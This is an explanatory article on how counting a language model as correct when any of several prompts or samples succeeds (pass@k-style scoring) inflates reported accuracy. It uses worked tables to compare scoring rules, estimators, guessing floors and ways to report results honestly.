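# Counting a language model as correct when any of several prompts succeeds: how it inflates accuracy and how to report it

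## What is counted when a model is asked in several ways

To measure any-prompt success, an evaluator asks a language model each test question in several wordings and counts the question as solved if at least one wording produces the right answer. More commonly, evaluators ask each question once, in one wording. The any-prompt score can't be lower than the score from any single wording in the set, and it is often a good deal higher, even though the model and the questions are the same. The rule comes from code generation, where it is called pass@k and there is a good reason for it. Much of the trouble with the score is that this reason doesn't always apply to other kinds of question.

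### Prompts, questions and replies

A language model continues a piece of text called the prompt. In a test, the prompt contains a question (a sum, say, or which company made a piece of software) and usually some instructions, like to think step by step or to reply with one word. The evaluator marks each reply right or wrong against an answer key that the model doesn't see.

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so ten runs of one prompt may give ten different replies. The temperature setting controls how often less probable tokens are drawn, which is almost never at a low temperature and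 more often at a high one. In practice, there is some variation even without random draws. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, list limited floating-point precision and the way a system runs many jobs at once among the causes.

The same question can be worded in many ways. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) uses instruction templates, which are strings with a gap for each test item. "Write a word that omits the letter" and "Write a word that lacks the letter" are two templates for one task, and most English speakers would take them for the same request. Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, scored 54% with "omits" and 81% with "lacks". Such templates are easy to produce. Mizrahi and colleagues had a language model write them and a person check them, and ended up with about 240 valid templates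 per task on one benchmark and 175 on another.

Researchers can also reword the question itself, as Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) do in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases, removed near-copies, and ran two automatic checks for changes in meaning. Human annotators who judged about 1,250 pairs agreed with the result 92% to 98% of the time. Thirteen models then answered with deterministic decoding, so that a changed answer would come from the wording rather than from random sampling.

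*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models picked at least two different answers in 15% to 30% of cases when the question was paraphrased. Because answers change with the wording, a model's measured accuracy depends on how the evaluator combines the results.

### Five questions, four prompts

A made-up test has five questions, each asked in four wordings, A to D. K, the number of prompts per question, is therefore 4. A 1 means the reply matched the answer key.

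| Question | A | B | C | D | Any prompt right | All prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 80% | 20% |

The same twenty replies give scores from 20% to 80%, depending on what is counted. Single-prompt accuracy is shown at the bottom of each prompt's column. An evaluator who chose prompt A before the test would report 40%, and one who chose C would report 60%. Average-prompt accuracy is the mean of the four figures, 45%. Best-prompt accuracy is the highest of them, 60%, from using prompt C on every question. Any-prompt success is 80%, because at least one prompt succeeds on every question except Q5. All-prompt success is 20%, because all four prompts succeed only on Q1.

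(A 1 doesn't show how the model arrived at the answer, and some 1s may be luck. Every scoring rule has a guessing floor, the score that pure guessing would earn under it. With four options to choose from, that is 25% for a single prompt, and more if the evaluator allows several different guesses.)

The three middle scores would come in the same order, apart from ties, for any set of results. Average-prompt accuracy is at most best-prompt accuracy, because a mean can't exceed the largest of the numbers averaged. The two are equal only if all the prompts score the same. Best-prompt accuracy is at most any-prompt success, because every question the best prompt gets right also counts as a success under "any". Here the best prompt is C, and the "any" column has a 1 wherever C does, and also for Q4, which only D gets right. Best-prompt accuracy would equal any-prompt success only if one prompt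 got every question that any of the others got.

In symbols, let c(i, j) be 1 if prompt j gets question i right and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the number of questions. Then

- best-prompt accuracy = maxⱼ [ (1/N) Σᵢ c(i, j) ]
- any-prompt success = (1/N) Σᵢ [ maxⱼ c(i, j) ]

The two measures differ only in where the maximum is taken: outside the sum, it selects one prompt for the whole test, while inside the sum it selects a prompt for each question, which requires the answer key. To get 80% from this model, someone would have to ask Q3 with prompt C and Q4 with prompt D, and only the marked answers show which prompt to use for each. Best-prompt accuracy also requires the key, but only once. The evaluator can then use prompt C on unmarked questions, whereas the choices behind the 80% give no rule for picking prompts for new questions.

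All-prompt success is the lowest score because it takes the worst prompt for each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of elementary tasks, uses a stricter score called "family pass^k", which requires success on every repeated run and on every closely related variant of a task. The difference between any-prompt and all-prompt success is the share of questions that the model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others, which in the table is three out of five. If there were no such questions, all of these scores would be equal.

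A model's measured accuracy depends on how its answers to different wordings of a question are counted. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models repeating common falsehoods, Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 got 76.3% right in the original wording and 73.7% on average over the paraphrases. It scored 85.7% when a question counted as correct if any wording succeeded, and 58.5% when every wording had to succeed. The spread was wider for Llama-3 8B, a weaker model, which got 28.8% in the original wording and 29.6% on average, but 51.0% under the "any" rule and 13.1% under the "all" rule. Compared with the original wording, averaging changed either model's accuracy by less than 3 points, while the "any" rule added 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 22 for Llama-3 8B.

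Those results can't include best-prompt accuracy, because the paraphrases were written separately for each question and no single prompt was used for all of them. The score makes sense only for templates that apply to every question, and it can be much higher than average-prompt accuracy. On a rhyming task, Mizrahi and colleagues found that two of their 16 models, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B, tied for first place with a best-prompt accuracy of 74%, while their average-prompt accuracies were 17% and 15%. They recommend the average to developers presenting a new model, and the maximum to someone who can choose the one template their application will use. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, uses both.

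The names of these measures are easy to confuse. Mizrahi and colleagues' "maximum performance" is best-prompt accuracy, which would be 60% in the table, while Faghih and colleagues' "maximum capability" is any-prompt success, which would be 80%. A reader who sees "maximum" in a results table needs to find out whether the maximum was taken for each question before averaging, or over the prompts' average accuracies.

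### Where pass@k comes from

*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for turning pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary English, into working C++. The system produced up to 100 candidate translations of each line and searched through the combinations. It had a budget of B trials, and in each one it could compile one program and run it on a few public test cases, each of which pairs an input with the correct output. It then had to submit a single program, which the researchers ran on the public tests and on hidden tests that the search had not used. Their "success rate at B" was the share of problems for which this program passed every test. With 100 trials, the best search method reached 44.7%, against about 25% for taking the top-ranked translation of every line.

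Most people now know the score as pass@k, the name used in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which credits the metric to Kulal and colleagues. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 Python problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A problem counts as solved if any of k programs sampled from the same prompt passes its tests. Pass@k is the chance of that happening, which they estimated from 200 samples per problem.

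The 2019 paper used public tests to choose the program and hidden tests to help grade it, whereas the 2021 paper used the same unit tests for both. Chen and colleagues are open about this, describing pass@k as the result for the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests. Codex-S, one of their models, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% with 100 samples and the tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the sample to which the model had given the highest average log probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Choosing without the tests thus kept about 7 of the 40 points that the 99 extra samples had added. The model is long out of date, but the gap between having a correct answer among the samples and being able to pick it out has nothing to do with the model's age.

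Still, programmers often have tests. Someone with a decent test suite can generate a hundred programs, run them all and keep one that passes. For that person, 77.5% is a real success rate, as far as the tests can be trusted. The test suite is a checker, a way to recognise a correct answer without already having the answer key. More generally, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) state in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that pass@k is equivalent to the score a model would get if a perfect verifier selected one of its k answers.

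Most test questions, such as who developed a piece of software or in which year a battle took place, cannot be checked by running tests, but evaluators apply the rule to them too. Wang and colleagues count a coding task as solved if any attempt passes all the hidden tests, and a maths or reasoning task as solved if any response exactly matches the hidden correct answer. The two rates look alike, but a programmer could come close to the first by writing tests to pick out a working attempt. Picking out the correct response for the second requires the answer key, which a user who needs to ask the model does not have.

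### From k samples to K prompts

Any-prompt success, like pass@k, counts a model as correct on a question if at least one of several replies is correct. Pass@k takes k samples from one prompt, while any-prompt success takes one reply from each of K prompts.

Pass@k is a probability, and a new batch of samples would give a slightly different count. Any-prompt success under greedy decoding is a count over a fixed set of prompts, so rerunning the table of five questions and four prompts would give the same results, apart from any differences caused by hardware rounding. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, since someone else would have written different ones.

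Prompts, unlike samples, are not interchangeable. Samples from one prompt at one temperature all come from the same distribution, so k fully describes how many chances the model had. With prompts, the score depends on which ones are used as well as on their number, K. Suppose the evaluator of the made-up test used only two of the four prompts. A and B together solve Q1 and Q2, for a score of 40%, no better than either alone. C and D together solve four questions, for a score of 80%, as good as the full set. The other four pairs each score 60%. All six scores are accurate reports of any-prompt success at K = 2.

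Rewording can also reach answers that sampling can't. If the right answer has almost no probability under prompt A, a hundred samples from A will probably all be wrong, but prompt D changes that probability. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this: if the varied prompts differ in their chances of success, and none is much worse overall than the original, then the share of questions still unsolved after any number of tries is no larger with varied prompts than with a single one. They also tested varied prompts on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, with 100 solutions from GPT-4o-mini under each condition. Sampling from an unchanged prompt gave a pass@100 of 82.1%. Adding different problem-solving instructions gave 89.9%, but adding different role descriptions, such as "mentor" or "innovator", gave 82.6%, and adding grammatical nonsense gave 81.6%. This is one model on one benchmark,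 and the differences among the three lower figures may well be noise. Still, varying the text seems to help only when it affects how the model approaches the problem.

All four of those figures are labelled Pass@100, so a reader can't tell from the label whether the model saw one prompt or many. Evaluators can also combine the two kinds of try. Ten samples from each of four prompts make forty chances per question, and a report that mentions only the four prompts understates the number of chances. Faghih and colleagues, who used deterministic decoding throughout, call their setting and pass@k "complementary rather than directly comparable". That seems right, since a pass@10 of 70% measures success over repeated samples from one prompt, while an any-prompt success of 70% over ten wordings measures success over different prompts.

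### Top-k accuracy and majority vote

Two other scores also involve several answers and are easy to confuse with any-prompt success. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a study of factual recall that includes an early any-prompt score, gives an example that shows the difference well. It tested whether BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, could recall that Microsoft developed DirectX. After the words "DirectX is developed by", BERT's most likely word was Intel, with Microsoft second. After "DirectX is created by", Microsoft came first, just ahead of Intel. Microsoft also came first with a third prompt, which the researchers had extracted from Wikipedia text.

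Top-k accuracy uses one prompt and counts a success if the right answer is among the model's k most likely answers. Under top-5 accuracy, the first prompt succeeds because Microsoft is on the list. Any-prompt success also counts this fact as correct, but it uses only the model's first choice for each prompt and requires that choice to be right under at least one of the three wordings. Both scores are lenient, and neither tells a user which answer to accept, so someone who got Intel from one prompt and Microsoft from another would still have to choose between them.

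A majority vote submits one answer for marking, the one the model gave most often across prompts or samples. For DirectX, that answer is Microsoft, by two votes to one, and finding it doesn't require the answer key. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) applied the idea to samples from one model at a time. It took the most common final answer from 40 worked solutions per question, which beat ordinary step-by-step prompting in arithmetic on all four models tested. The rationale, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that different sound lines of reasoning lead to the same correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones.

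A majority vote can't always be worked out from a table of 1s and 0s, because the result can depend on whether the wrong replies agree with each other. In the made-up test, the vote is certain to get Q1 and Q2 right. Q3 and Q4 each have one right reply and three wrong ones, so the vote goes wrong if any two of the wrong replies match and ends in a four-way tie if none do. Unless a tie is broken in favour of the right answer, the vote scores 40%, which is half of any-prompt success and slightly below the average prompt. Some published votes avoid this problem by counting grades instead of answers. For their factual questions, Faghih and colleagues grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and take the most common grade. GPT-4.1 scored 75.1% on TruthfulQA this way. This is a reasonable summary of stability, but users couldn't apply the method themselves because it grades replies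 against the answer key before the vote.

A wider choice of prompts also affects a majority vote differently from any-prompt success. Only prompt D gets Q4 right, which is enough to count Q4 as an any-prompt success, but in a vote its reply is outnumbered three to one. Wang and colleagues report the same contrast on a larger scale. Varied prompts raised the score when one correct response was enough, but the advantage could disappear under majority voting.

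## Why the score rises with every added prompt

Adding a prompt can raise any-prompt success or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it, because a question still counts as correct if an earlier prompt succeeded on it. Suppose the evaluator of the made-up test adds a fifth prompt, E, that fails on every question. Average-prompt accuracy drops from 45% to 36% and all-prompt success from 20% to 0%, but any-prompt success stays at 80%. Suppose instead that E gets only Q5 right. Its accuracy of 20% is the lowest in the set, so adding it lowers the average from 45% to 40%, but any-prompt success rises to 100%.

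Repeated samples from one prompt have the same effect. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent's success rate on single attempts is at most its pass@k. For any k above 1, the single-attempt rate is strictly lower unless the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from the fact that a score rose between K = 1 and K = 5. The size of the rise is more informative, and it depends on how the model's successes are spread over the questions and how much the prompts agree.

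### Independent tries at one question

Take a single question that the model gets right with probability p on each try, and assume that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, so all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. In every other case at least one try succeeds, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)^K

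Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that one of their models solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 in a single try. By this formula, with five tries the model would solve the easiest problem almost every time, the middle one 61% of the time and the hardest 2.5% of the time. With 100 tries, it would almost certainly solve the middle problem and would have a 39% chance of solving the hardest.

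The gains shrink as K grows, because a new try raises the score only if all the earlier ones failed. Try number K + 1 therefore adds p(1 − p)^K. For the middle problem, the second try adds 14 percentage points and the tenth adds 3.

With random sampling, p is the chance that a new reply to the same prompt is correct. Under greedy decoding, rerunning a prompt gives the same reply, so the formula needs another source of randomness, which can be the choice of prompts. In that case, p is the share of wordings in a large imagined pool that produce a correct answer, and the K prompts are drawn from that pool at random. Few evaluators choose their prompts this way, which causes problems later.

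If the model samples its replies and each prompt has its own chance of success, the chance that at least one of K prompts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K). For a given average, this chance is higher when the prompts' individual chances are unequal. At least one of two prompts succeeds 75% of the time if each has a 50% chance, but 91% of the time if one has a 90% chance and the other 10%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that varied prompts can leave fewer questions unsolved than repeated samples from one prompt.

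### How success is spread over the questions

The value of p differs from question to question on a test. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes two imaginary models, one with a 50% chance of solving each question and another that always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. Both score 50% with one try, but after five independent tries the first scores 96.9% and the second still scores 50%.

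In a more realistic case between these two, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average of (1 − p)^K over that range is 1/(K + 1), so the expected score is K/(K + 1), or 83.3% at K = 5. The table gives the score for all three cases, each with an average accuracy of 50%.

| K | Half always right, half never | Success rates uniform from 0 to 1 | p = 0.5 on every question |
|---|---|---|---|
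| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 66.7% | 75% |
| 5 | 50% | 83.3% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 50% | 95.2% | over 99.9% |

Extra prompts don't change the score on questions that the model always or never gets right. The whole increase comes from the questions in between, which are the only ones in the right-hand column.

Average accuracy alone does not determine any-prompt success. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for K repeated samples with average accuracy s, the score is at most 1 − (1 − s)^K, and that it reaches this limit only if every question has the same chance p of being answered correctly on each sample. All K samples fail with probability (1 − p)^K, which falls steeply as p rises from zero and then flattens. Moving questions towards the extremes while keeping the same average therefore adds more failures at low p than it removes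 at high p, which lowers the score.

Training can cause such a move. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-2-2B, on worked solutions to school maths problems and drew 100 replies to each test question at several stages of training. As training went on, average single-try accuracy rose, but the questions drifted towards two groups, those the model nearly always solved and those it nearly never solved, and pass@k for larger k fell.

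Their explanation rests on an upper limit for the expected score, 1 − [(1 − s)² + Var(p)]^(K/2), where Var(p) is the variance of the success rates across questions. More variance lowers this limit, but the limit is loose. For the three cases in the table at K = 5, it gives 82.3%, 93.6% and 96.9%, while the true values are 50%, 83.3% and 96.9%. A drop in the limit also doesn't prove a drop in the score, so the measured fall in pass@k is better evidence here than the inequality.

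Dragoi and colleagues have a more exact way to describe the effect of K. For any threshold τ (tau), let G(τ) be the share of questions that the model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its tries. Pass@k is a weighted average of G(τ) over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). At k = 1 all thresholds count equally. At k = 5, two thirds of the weight falls on thresholds below 20%, and at k = 10 the figure is 89%. As k grows, the score depends less and less on how reliably the model solves a question, and approaches the share of questions that it has any chance at all of getting right. (Where a lucky guess can be correct, that may be every question in the test.)

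The score can take many tries to approach its limit. On one question with a fixed success rate p, each added try cuts the chance of total failure by the same proportion. Over a whole test, the share of unsolved questions usually falls more slowly, because a few very hard questions remain unsolved long after the rest. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, the expected unsolved share after K tries is 1/(K + 1), so halving it takes about twice as many tries, whereas with p = 0.5 on every question one more try is enough. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found both patterns in Pythia models' attempts at 128 competition maths problems. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, but the average over problems fell more slowly, as a power law. They prove that the average follows a power law only if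 enough problems have success rates close to zero.

### Agreement between prompts

With two prompts, the share of questions that at least one gets right is the sum of their accuracies minus their agreement, the share that both get right. In the made-up test, A and B succeed on the same two questions, so their combined score is 40 + 40 − 40 = 40%. C and D both succeed only on Q1, so their combined score is 60 + 40 − 20 = 80%. If the prompts in each pair had succeeded independently, the expected scores would have been 64% for A and B and 76% for C and D.

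A and B agree more than independent prompts would, and C and D agree slightly less. Bay and Yearick's upper limit rules out less agreement than independence for repeated samples, which are interchangeable and could in principle go on forever, but not for a few chosen prompts. Two prompts that each solve a different half of a test have an average accuracy of 50% and an any-prompt success of 100%, above the 75% that the limit would allow. Choosing prompts that cover each other's failures can therefore raise any-prompt success above what the independent formula gives.

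For repeated samples, agreement between tries is another measure of how much the success rate p varies across questions. Bay and Yearick measure it as the correlation between two tries at the same question, which equals Var(p) / [s(1 − s)]. This is 1 if the model always solves some questions and never solves the others, 1/3 if success rates are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, and 0 if every question has the same p. They calculated values from 0.41 to 0.61 using published logs of 10,000 replies per problem by two Llama-3 models on two maths benchmarks. In other logs, where a smaller Llama model had attempted 500 problems in five separate sessions, they found almost no dependence between tries beyond what the difficulty of the problem explained.

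*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) points out that tries sharing a prompt can still be independent, because repeated draws from a fixed distribution are independent however similar they look. But pooling easy and hard questions produces a correlation between tries, even if the tries at each question are independent.

We can use one of the logs to estimate how much this lowers the score. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH benchmark problems in 27% of its tries, and the correlation was 0.48. If every problem had the same 27% chance of being solved on each try, five tries would solve 79% of them. If the success rates instead follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) with the measured correlation, five tries would solve about 50%.

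*UpSkill* (2026) suggests converting k correlated tries into an "effective" number of independent ones, k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ], where ρ (rho) is the correlation, and calls the rule crude. In the uniform case, five tries would count as 2.1 independent ones, which gives a score of 77% when the true value is 83.3%. The error grows with k. For uniform success rates, the effective number never exceeds three, so the estimated score never exceeds 87.5%, though the true score approaches 100%. Bay and Yearick use the same expression to calculate how precisely a batch of samples measures average accuracy, and it is exact for that purpose. They treat the chance of at least one success separately.

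Different wordings can also give the same result for reasons unrelated to difficulty, for example because they share a phrase that misleads the model. The results of Faghih and colleagues on TruthfulQA suggest that rewordings often succeed or fail on the same questions. If all the questions were equally hard, two independent tries at Llama-3 8B's average accuracy would have scored 50.4%, about the same as the 51.0% "any" score for the whole set of wordings. For GPT-4.1, two such tries would have scored 93.1%, more than the "any" score of 85.7%.

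The same researchers report conflicting results in up to 47% of paraphrase sets, but many of those conflicts can't raise any-prompt success. On the factual questions, for instance, a set counts as conflicting if the model answers one wording wrongly and declines to answer another.

*Humanity's First Exam* shows low agreement between prompts, at least among failures. It groups prompts into families of four related prompts and runs each prompt six times. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt, and failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others. An any-prompt rule would count all these families as solved. The tasks are easy for people and the models get most of them right, so there is probably little variation in difficulty to make failures coincide. The four prompts are also variants of a task and may differ more than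 paraphrases do.

### Estimating the score from a batch of replies

To measure pass@5, an evaluator could draw five replies per question and note whether any is right. The result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead used all 200 of their replies to each problem. If c of the n replies to a question are right, their estimate for K tries is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. The denominator counts every possible group of K replies, and the numerator counts the groups that consist only of wrong ones. The formula thus gives the share of groups that contain at least one right reply. If there are fewer than K wrong replies, no group can be all wrong, and the estimate is 1. The evaluator then averages the estimates over the questions.

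Here is the calculation for the made-up test, where n = 4:

| Question | Right replies (c) | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q2 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Q4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Q5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 45% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

Only prompt C gets Q3 right. Four prompts make six pairs, and three of those pairs leave C out, so the estimate for Q3 at K = 2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The 60% for K = 2 is the mean of the scores for the six pairs. At K = 1 the overall score is average-prompt accuracy, and at K = 4 it is any-prompt success for the full set.

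When k = n there is only one possible group, so the estimator has nothing to average over. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses the formula with eight replies per question and values of k up to 8. Its pass@8 records whether any of the eight replies was right, so it is as noisy as a plain count. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) warn that model rankings based on pass@k are often unstable when samples are few. They recommend estimating the underlying success probability instead and reporting it with a range of plausible values.

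Chen and colleagues show that estimating p as c/n and putting the result into 1 − (1 − p)^K gives too low a figure on average. Suppose p is 0.5 and K is 2, so the right answer is 75%, and the evaluator draws two replies. Both are wrong a quarter of the time, one is right half of the time, and both are right a quarter of the time. In these cases the c/n method gives 0%, 75% and 100%, which averages to 62.5%. The proper estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages to 75%.

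The two methods differ only when one reply is right and the other is wrong. Taking both replies then guarantees a right one, but the shortcut allows for drawing the wrong reply twice, so it gives a lower score. Such repeats become rarer with more replies and the bias shrinks, but Chen and colleagues found that some remained even when n was more than five times k. An evaluator who uses the shortcut can therefore raise a model's score by drawing more replies. Dang and colleagues used the shortcut with 100 replies per question and values of K up to 32, so their figures for K = 32 are probably a little low.

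Putting the test's average accuracy into the formula causes the opposite error, an overestimate, because it ignores how accuracy varies across questions. In the made-up test at K = 4, the actual any-prompt success is 80%. The formula gives 90.8% with the overall average of 45%, and 67.3% with c/n for each question.

### What the estimator assumes

Chen and colleagues' proof that the estimator is right on average assumes that the n replies to a question are independent tries with the same chance of success. Each reply must also be a complete attempt. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k* (a different paper from Dragoi and colleagues', which has the same main title), describe an implementation that broke this requirement by setting n to the number of unit tests for a single program and c to the number of tests that the program passed.

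They illustrate the error with two imaginary agents. One submits a program that passes 4 of 10 tests, and the other submits one that passes 2 of 5. Both programs pass 40% of their tests, and both are failures, yet the formula gives a "pass@5" of 0.976 for the first and 1.000 for the second. The second agent gets a perfect score for one broken program because it failed only three tests, so any five tests chosen must include one that passed.

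The researchers then simulated three agents that each made eight attempts at ten tasks. The mistaken method gave scores of 0.96 to 0.98. When they counted attempts instead of tests, one agent scored 0.125 and the other two scored zero. The same agent scored highest both ways, so the error exaggerated the scores without reversing any ranking. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues call the mistake current practice, but their demonstration concerns their own framework, CodeBench, and uses made-up data, so it shows how large the error can be but not how common it is.

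They name the corrected score "reliability@k" and describe it as the chance that a single deliberate attempt succeeds, which is true only at k = 1. At k = 5, it is still the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. The best agent scored 0.125 at k = 5, which corresponds to two successes in 80 attempts (eight at each of ten tasks), or 2.5%.

The estimator also depends on a failed try leaving the task unchanged. A wrong program does no harm if the evaluator runs it in isolation, but an agent that operates software by clicking and typing may delete a file or send a message before it fails. D'Oro and colleagues argue that pass@k is the wrong measure for such agents because their usefulness depends on whether a single attempt succeeds.

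They also showed that a script can score well without looking at the screen if a benchmark's tasks always start from the same state. The script repeats the stored actions from one successful run of each task. It scored 71.1% on the OSWorld benchmark, against 70.6% for the model it copied, and 41.5% against 32.7% on MobileWorld. On the researchers' own benchmark, which varies the data and appearance of the apps, it scored 6.9% against the model's 45.7%. They prove that if a benchmark is fully predictable, the expected score of such a script equals the original agent's pass@k. A list of the winning prompt for each test question would work in much the same way.

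Hand-picked prompts break the assumption that all tries have the same chance of success. One prompt may be much better than another, and under greedy decoding the results involve no chance. The formula still counts correctly, but its result applies only to these four prompts. The 60% for K = 2 is the average score when two of them are drawn at random. It doesn't predict the score for two prompts that somebody else might write, and the calculation can't be extended to K = 5. The 60% would also estimate the score for random pairs from a larger pool, such as the roughly 240 templates per task that Mizrahi and colleagues collected, but only if the evaluator had drawn the four prompts at random from that pool.

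The figure also depends on which near-copies are in the set. In the made-up test, prompt B duplicates A's results. If the evaluator drops B, any-prompt success for the full set stays at 80%, but the estimate for K = 2 rises from 60% to 66.7% because a random pair can no longer consist of A and B.

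## How guesses, slanted prompts and grading errors count as successes

A reply can be marked correct even if the model can't reliably answer the question. The model may guess correctly, the prompt may happen to push it towards the right option, or the grader may accept a wrong reply. Using K prompts per question instead of one gives K chances for this to happen, and any-prompt success counts the question as correct if it happens even once.

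### The guessing floor

Suppose a model picks at random among m options and makes a new, independent guess for each prompt. Each guess is right with probability 1/m, so by the formula for independent tries the guessing floor is

1 − (1 − 1/m)^K

| Possible answers (m) | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 96.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 25% | 43.8% | 76.3% | 94.4% | over 99.9% |
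| 10 | 10% | 19% | 41.0% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 6.6% | 15.6% | 28.8% | 96.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

On a four-option test, a model that picks a letter at random for each of five prompts will have an any-prompt success rate of about 76%. If the model can rule out two wrong options and guesses between the other two, the rate rises to 96.9%.

A high floor also shrinks the differences between models' scores. Suppose one model can correctly answer 40% of the questions on a four-option test, another can answer 60%, and both guess on the rest. They score 55% and 70% with one prompt, but 85.8% and 90.5% with five, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to less than 5.

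The formula assumes that guesses are independent across prompts, which may not be true under greedy decoding. If a model picks the same letter under every wording when it doesn't know the answer, extra prompts add nothing and guessing still scores 25%. The floor therefore applies to a model whose guesses vary at random. In practice, guessing may contribute less or, with some sets of prompts, more.

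Some researchers leave multiple-choice questions out of pass@k tests because models can guess the answers. Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025) removed them from a visual maths benchmark in *ProxyThinker*, a study of models that reason about images. That left 114 problems, so each one counts for almost a percentage point of the score. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) also left purely multiple-choice tasks out of their pass@k results in *INFUSER*, a method in which one copy of a model writes training questions for another.

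Another option is to make guessing harder. *IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of engineering knowledge, measured pass@k on questions with several correct options and gave credit only for selecting exactly the right set. Four options allow 15 non-empty selections, so five random guesses would succeed 29% of the time, compared with 76% on a four-option question with one correct answer.

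Even so, the ranking of models depended on k. On the Chinese questions, GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning effort, led Llama-3.1-8B by 57.7% to 37.9% with one sample but trailed it by 63.4% to 65.2% with five. The researchers attribute Llama's larger gain to inconsistency between samples, which seems right, because a model that keeps changing its selection tries more of the possible sets than one that repeats itself, whether or not it knows more.

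Guessing can also succeed on open questions if few answers are plausible. Dragoi and colleagues describe a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved all of them when allowed 8,192 tries at each. Random guessing among the 30 values would be expected to solve more than 99% of them after 136 tries, so the perfect score is no evidence of reasoning. On a second set of problems, which differed from those the researchers had used to train some comparison models, Qwen's coverage fell sharply when a problem counted as solved only if at least 2.5% of tries were correct.

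Random guessing still inflates accuracy when there are more possible answers, but it takes more tries. The answers in AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 12% of the problems in 128 tries and 64% in 1,024.

Requiring every prompt to succeed makes guesses much less likely to count as correct. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a model guessing among five options has about a one in ten million chance of getting a question right ten times out of ten. Under the "any" rule, the same ten guesses would succeed on 89% of questions. However, when every reply must be right, one confusing prompt in ten is enough to fail a model that knows the answer.

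### Prompts that push towards different answers

Random guesses sometimes repeat a letter, which wastes a try. Prompts can avoid these repeats by each pushing the model towards a different letter, for example by ending with "If unsure, answer A". Suppose four such prompts are used on a four-option test whose right answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D. A model with no knowledge answers A to every question under one prompt, B under the next, and so on, so one of the four prompts gets each question right.

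Each prompt scores 25%, so average-prompt and best-prompt accuracy are both 25%, and all-prompt success is zero. Any-prompt success is 100%, because exactly one of the prompts leads the model to the correct letter on each question. Four independent random guesses per question would include the correct letter 68.4% of the time.

An evaluator could produce such a set by accident. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that language models tend to prefer some option letters to others. To correct for this, an evaluator may ask each four-option question four times, rotating the options so that every answer appears once in each position. This is sound if the evaluator averages the scores, since a model that always picks A then gets 25%. Under the "any" rule the same model gets 100%, because the right answer is in position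 A once per question.

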